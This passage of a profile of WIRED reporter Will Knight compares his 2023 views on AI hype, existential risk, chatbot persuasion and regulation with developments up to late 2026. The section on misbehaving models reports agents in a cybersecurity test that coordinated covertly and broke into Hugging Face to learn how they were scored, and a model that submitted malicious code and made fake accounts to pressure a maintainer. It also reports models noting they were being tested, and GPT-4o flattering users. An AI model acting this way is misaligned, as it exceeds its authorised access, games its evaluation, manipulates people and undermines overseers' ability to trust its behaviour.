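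At the end of the year he reported on Ergo, a model Amazon released on 1 December. Gillin (2026) describes it in the title *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*. "Agentic coding" means that the model can carry out a programming job over many steps, rather than just suggest a line or two. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model's connection strengths, run it on their own machines and adapt it with their own data.

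Ergo does well on some tests and falls far behind on others. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Amazon (2026) gave it a score of 74.2, slightly above the leading closed models Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but below Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from China, at 77.9. On Terminal-Bench Science it scored 21.3, against 35.7 for Kimi and 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Ergo beat Kimi by 65.4 to 58.6 on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, but Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. That result is more informative because Amazon kept the tasks out of the training data, though Amazon also chose them.

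The release involves two subjects Knight has long covered, competition among big cloud companies and AI in China. Amazon is one of the cloud companies he expected in 2018 to compete for the lead in AI, and the strongest open-weight competitor to its model is Chinese.

### Fast Forward, AI Lab and Made in China

Knight has written two newsletters for WIRED. The earlier one, Fast Forward, was about how AI and other new technology might change people's lives. Tom Simonite launched and edited it, according to a Talking Biz News notice about his next job. Simonite had covered AI for WIRED before he became an editor and, like Knight, had come from MIT Technology Review.

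VC Sheet, an online directory of investors and reporters, lists Knight as the writer of Fast Forward. A directory is a weak source on its own, but the listing doesn't conflict with Simonite's role, since Knight could write the newsletter while Simonite edited it.

His social media profiles now link to AI Lab, which seems to have replaced Fast Forward. The directory's entry is undated, so it's unclear when the change came or when AI Lab started. It's also unclear whether AI Lab was still coming out regularly in December 2026, since a link can stay on a profile after a newsletter has stopped. Colleagues have sometimes filled in for him, including Kate Knibbs, who covers AI and copyright, so an edition of AI Lab isn't necessarily Knight's work.

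Knight's reporting from the Shanghai conference appeared in Made in China, WIRED's newsletter about Chinese technology, but Zeyi Yang and Louise Matsakis write the newsletter.

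## What has he said about AI hype, risk and regulation?

Knight's articles mostly relay other people's opinions. He gave the fullest account of his own in an October 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said more than once that he didn't know the answer, and he called his view of AI's future "a hunch", so it would be unfair to treat it as a firm forecast. But he did take positions on several questions that events over the next three years partly answered.

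### Hype and scaling

In 2023 Knight thought people kept seeing a program do one difficult thing well and wrongly concluding that machines were becoming generally capable, like a person. He remembered coverage of Deep Blue that treated it as "some giant brain" about to take over everything. People reacted the same way to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and to AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. Each could do only its own task. He thought people made this mistake because it is human nature to readily see intelligence in other things.

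He thought ChatGPT strengthened the illusion because it uses language. When two people talk, each assumes the other has a mind. Neither can prove it, but conversation depends on the assumption, and people make it out of habit when they talk to a chatbot.

He was still impressed by ChatGPT. He said the past year "blew everybody's socks off", because many researchers had believed that deep learning would never lead to such abilities. Researchers then achieved them largely through scaling, which means improving a model by using more data, more computing power and a larger network. He considered this extraordinary because the difficulty of language had helped cause earlier AI winters.

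Knight doubted the next step in the argument, that progress would simply continue to human level and beyond. OpenAI itself had suggested that there might not be much more to gain from scale alone. He also thought that models trained to predict the next word lacked much of what linguists, neuroscientists and others had found in human intelligence, the only example anyone has. He said more of the same didn't seem likely to fill the gaps, "but I would not bet on that." The "but" suggests that he wouldn't bet on his own doubts, though he could have meant that he wouldn't bet on scaling.

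Some other journalists became much more confident. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview about AI hype, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein said in March 2025 that people from AI labs and government kept telling him "It's really about to happen". They meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

By December 2026, AI had advanced well beyond what Knight seems to have expected, at least in mathematics. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Earlier that month, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *AI #193* a warning from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the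 company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic had reason to sound impressive while selling shares, but it also risked lawsuits if it misled investors.

Knight's doubts about relying on scale alone have held up better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published in November 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calculated that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling normally brings diminishing returns, so better methods probably contributed a lot.

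There is also good evidence that AI still lacks something. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) described a test called Humanity's Sixth Sense, which asks about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People got 93.1% of the answers right, while the best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. The most common mistake was missing a decisive detail. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more interested in how well language models did at tasks that many people had assumed would need a different kind of AI.

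Knight's hunch has therefore only partly held up. A system that struggles with a bookcase doesn't match people at every task. But AI is no longer a series of narrow feats, since the same few models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations.

### Existential risk

Knight said in 2023 that the idea of existential risk from AI, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, had upended the field of AI ethics within a year. People who had worked on bias and misinformation were losing attention to people who talked about long-term dangers that depended on the development of artificial general intelligence or something more capable. The British government was about to hold an international summit largely on those dangers.

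Knight worried that governments would neglect harms "you could actually hold companies to account on". Someone denied a loan by biased software can complain to a regulator or a court, but nobody can claim damages for an extinction that hasn't happened. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, shares his suspicion of such talk. Its paper *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" in its full title. Knight didn't rule out the danger, however. He said nobody could disprove the possibility of a chatbot getting hold of nuclear codes, and that it was a worry.

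People who put existential risk first reply that a dangerous machine needn't resemble a person. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, resources and knowledge of one's surroundings, so a very intelligent system with a goal would try to get them and would disempower anyone in its way. The argument doesn't require the system to hate people or be conscious.

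Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading advocate of this position, thinks developers don't know how to avoid this by choosing harmless goals. Clearer Thinking's 2025 interview with him, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, discusses his distinction between "grown" and "crafted" systems. Developers grow a neural network by training it instead of designing its parts, and because of the black box problem, nobody can reliably tell what drives it has acquired.

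Soares also has an answer to Knight's point about accountability. The description of the radio interview *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2026) sums up his view as everything being fine "until it isn't". If that is right, good behaviour so far is weak evidence of safety, and waiting for a harm and then punishing the company would fail in the case that matters most.

The weakest step is the claim that a capable system will seek power by default. A chess program tries to win without seeking power outside the game, and a more general system might also have limited aims. Knight noted in 2023 that language models didn't set their own goals. That is less reassuring now that companies sell agents that work on a task for hours or days, though people still choose most of those tasks.

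Knight was closer to Soares than his complaints about the debate suggest. Researchers he respected had listed the models' lack of goals and of a consistent self among their limitations, and he wondered whether anyone should want to give models these traits. He said developers were imitating human intelligence, and "we have a lot of problems with very intelligent humans." He insisted that he wasn't asking about existential risk, but a person worried about extinction would ask the same question.

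The two sides also agree that governments have done too little. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to an article for Knight's old magazine, AI safety advocates argue that without more regulation the industry could rush towards systems it can't control. Knight thought much stricter and more meaningful rules were possible. The two sides differ over what regulators should address first.

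His fear that talk of extinction would crowd out everything else has mostly not come true. In March, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. By October the subject was back, and Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) described a world that seemed to be "waking up" to warnings about rogue AI. But companies were also facing many lawsuits over more immediate harms.

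### Persuasion by chatbots

The neglected harm Knight raised most often in 2023 was persuasion. He thought a conversation with a machine could shift someone's views slightly, just as a conversation with a person can. A company might use this to sell things, and a government might use it for propaganda too subtle for people to recognize. He imagined Amazon's assistant Alexa recommending a product very convincingly because someone had programmed it to be persuasive.

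His argument rested on how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and a second program typically learns to predict their judgements. The developer then adjusts the model so that its answers score well. Knight pointed out that the same process could train a model to sell, if the judges favoured answers that made them want a product.

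OpenAI accidentally caused a related problem with an update to its GPT-4o model, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update in April 2025 and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so a system trained on their approval can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

Knight was also uneasy about people using ChatGPT for emotional support. Someone he believed was at OpenAI had compared using ChatGPT's new voice feature to talking to a therapist. He objected that therapists train for the job, whereas a language model had learned from "god knows what on Reddit".

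On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for users of different ages. The courts have not yet decided these cases, which concern the kind of harm Knight had in mind when he talked about therapists. His fear of hidden sales pitches and state propaganda in chatbots is harder to assess, partly because a successful campaign would be hard to notice.

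### Misbehaving models and outside scrutiny

Knight complained in 2023 that much of the discussion of existential risk had become "a bit performative", and he wanted more detail. Researchers had written papers about models that tried to deceive people, and he asked whether this was really a problem and whether developers could easily fix it.

It came to look like a real problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test calculated their scores.

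In another test that month, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's follow-up, reports that the model attacked just as often when researchers replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside one, and an easy fix seems unlikely.

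People disagree about who or what was at fault in such incidents. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames the company behind the hacking test. He compares it to someone putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate and hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed another sceptic about what the incidents showed. Even if OpenAI was careless, its agents could still have shown a small version of what Soares fears, since they took over someone else's computers in pursuit of a score, though they were a long way from disempowering anyone.

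In 2023, Knight argued that AI companies should let outsiders examine their models. He found it "very weird" that they could advertise perhaps the most powerful technology in history and refuse to let people look at it. He was also suspicious of the companies' proposals for a national register and a system of permits. He thought the rules would cover only the companies that had asked for them, and that those companies still wouldn't reveal how their models worked. He raised a similar concern in a later article on companies' influence over AI rules, which StationLM describes as a piece on regulatory capture.

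Outside testing has improved since then, partly because the British government used the summit that Knight was wary of to launch what is now the AI Security Institute. So attention to extreme risks produced some of the scrutiny he wanted. But the institute depends on the goodwill of others. Washington asked American labs to withhold new models from it, then dropped the request, according to Linford (2026), in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*.

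### Regulation

Knight didn't expect "hugely meaningful regulations" in 2023. He thought much of what governments were doing was theatre. The White House had recently persuaded leading AI companies to accept voluntary safety commitments, and he thought this was mainly a response to public concern.

Knight thought the US government had little interest in going further. Experts kept telling it that AI would transform the economy, and it also saw a possible military advantage. It had similarly been reluctant to regulate self-driving cars because it wanted the industry to take off. Rich companies were also lobbying hard. Knight acknowledged that AI might present special difficulties and that he was no expert on regulation, but pointed out that biotechnology is complicated and fast-moving too.

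At first Knight seemed too pessimistic. Within weeks of the interview, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Three days later he issued another, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which was a clear example of the motive Knight had described.

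Federal policy towards AI developers still relied heavily on promises in late 2026. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, and six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none was law as of 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Knight's expectation has therefore held for federal law, though it could soon prove wrong if one of those bills passes.

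It has held up less well elsewhere. In September 2025 California adopted a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Knight had called the European Union's proposals only "slightly more stringent", but the law the EU adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the worst violations. The US government has also regulated chip exports to China in great detail, but that fits his explanation, since those rules are meant to protect America's advantage.

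### China, consciousness and later remarks

Knight said in 2023 that he was alarmed by how hawkish Washington had become about China. In 2025 he warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI through isolationism. Hostility to one rival is different from isolationism, but both remarks suggest that he sees a downside to treating AI purely as a national contest.

It is too early to say whether the warning was right. China's Kimi K3 scored only 25.5% on the visual reasoning test that Clark described, less than half GPT-6 Astra's score. But its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat the leading American models on the software engineering test that Amazon used for Ergo.

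Knight also said in 2025 that language models don't seem to be conscious. This is consistent with his earlier argument that people assume there is a mind behind fluent conversation.

He doesn't appear to have publicly revisited his 2023 expectations, so it is unclear whether the advances of 2026 changed his mind about human-level AI. He has become more impressed by robots, though. In the WIRED podcast episode *Move Aside, Chatbots*, he explained how AI was rapidly improving humanoid robots, which had been famous for their clumsiness only a few years earlier.
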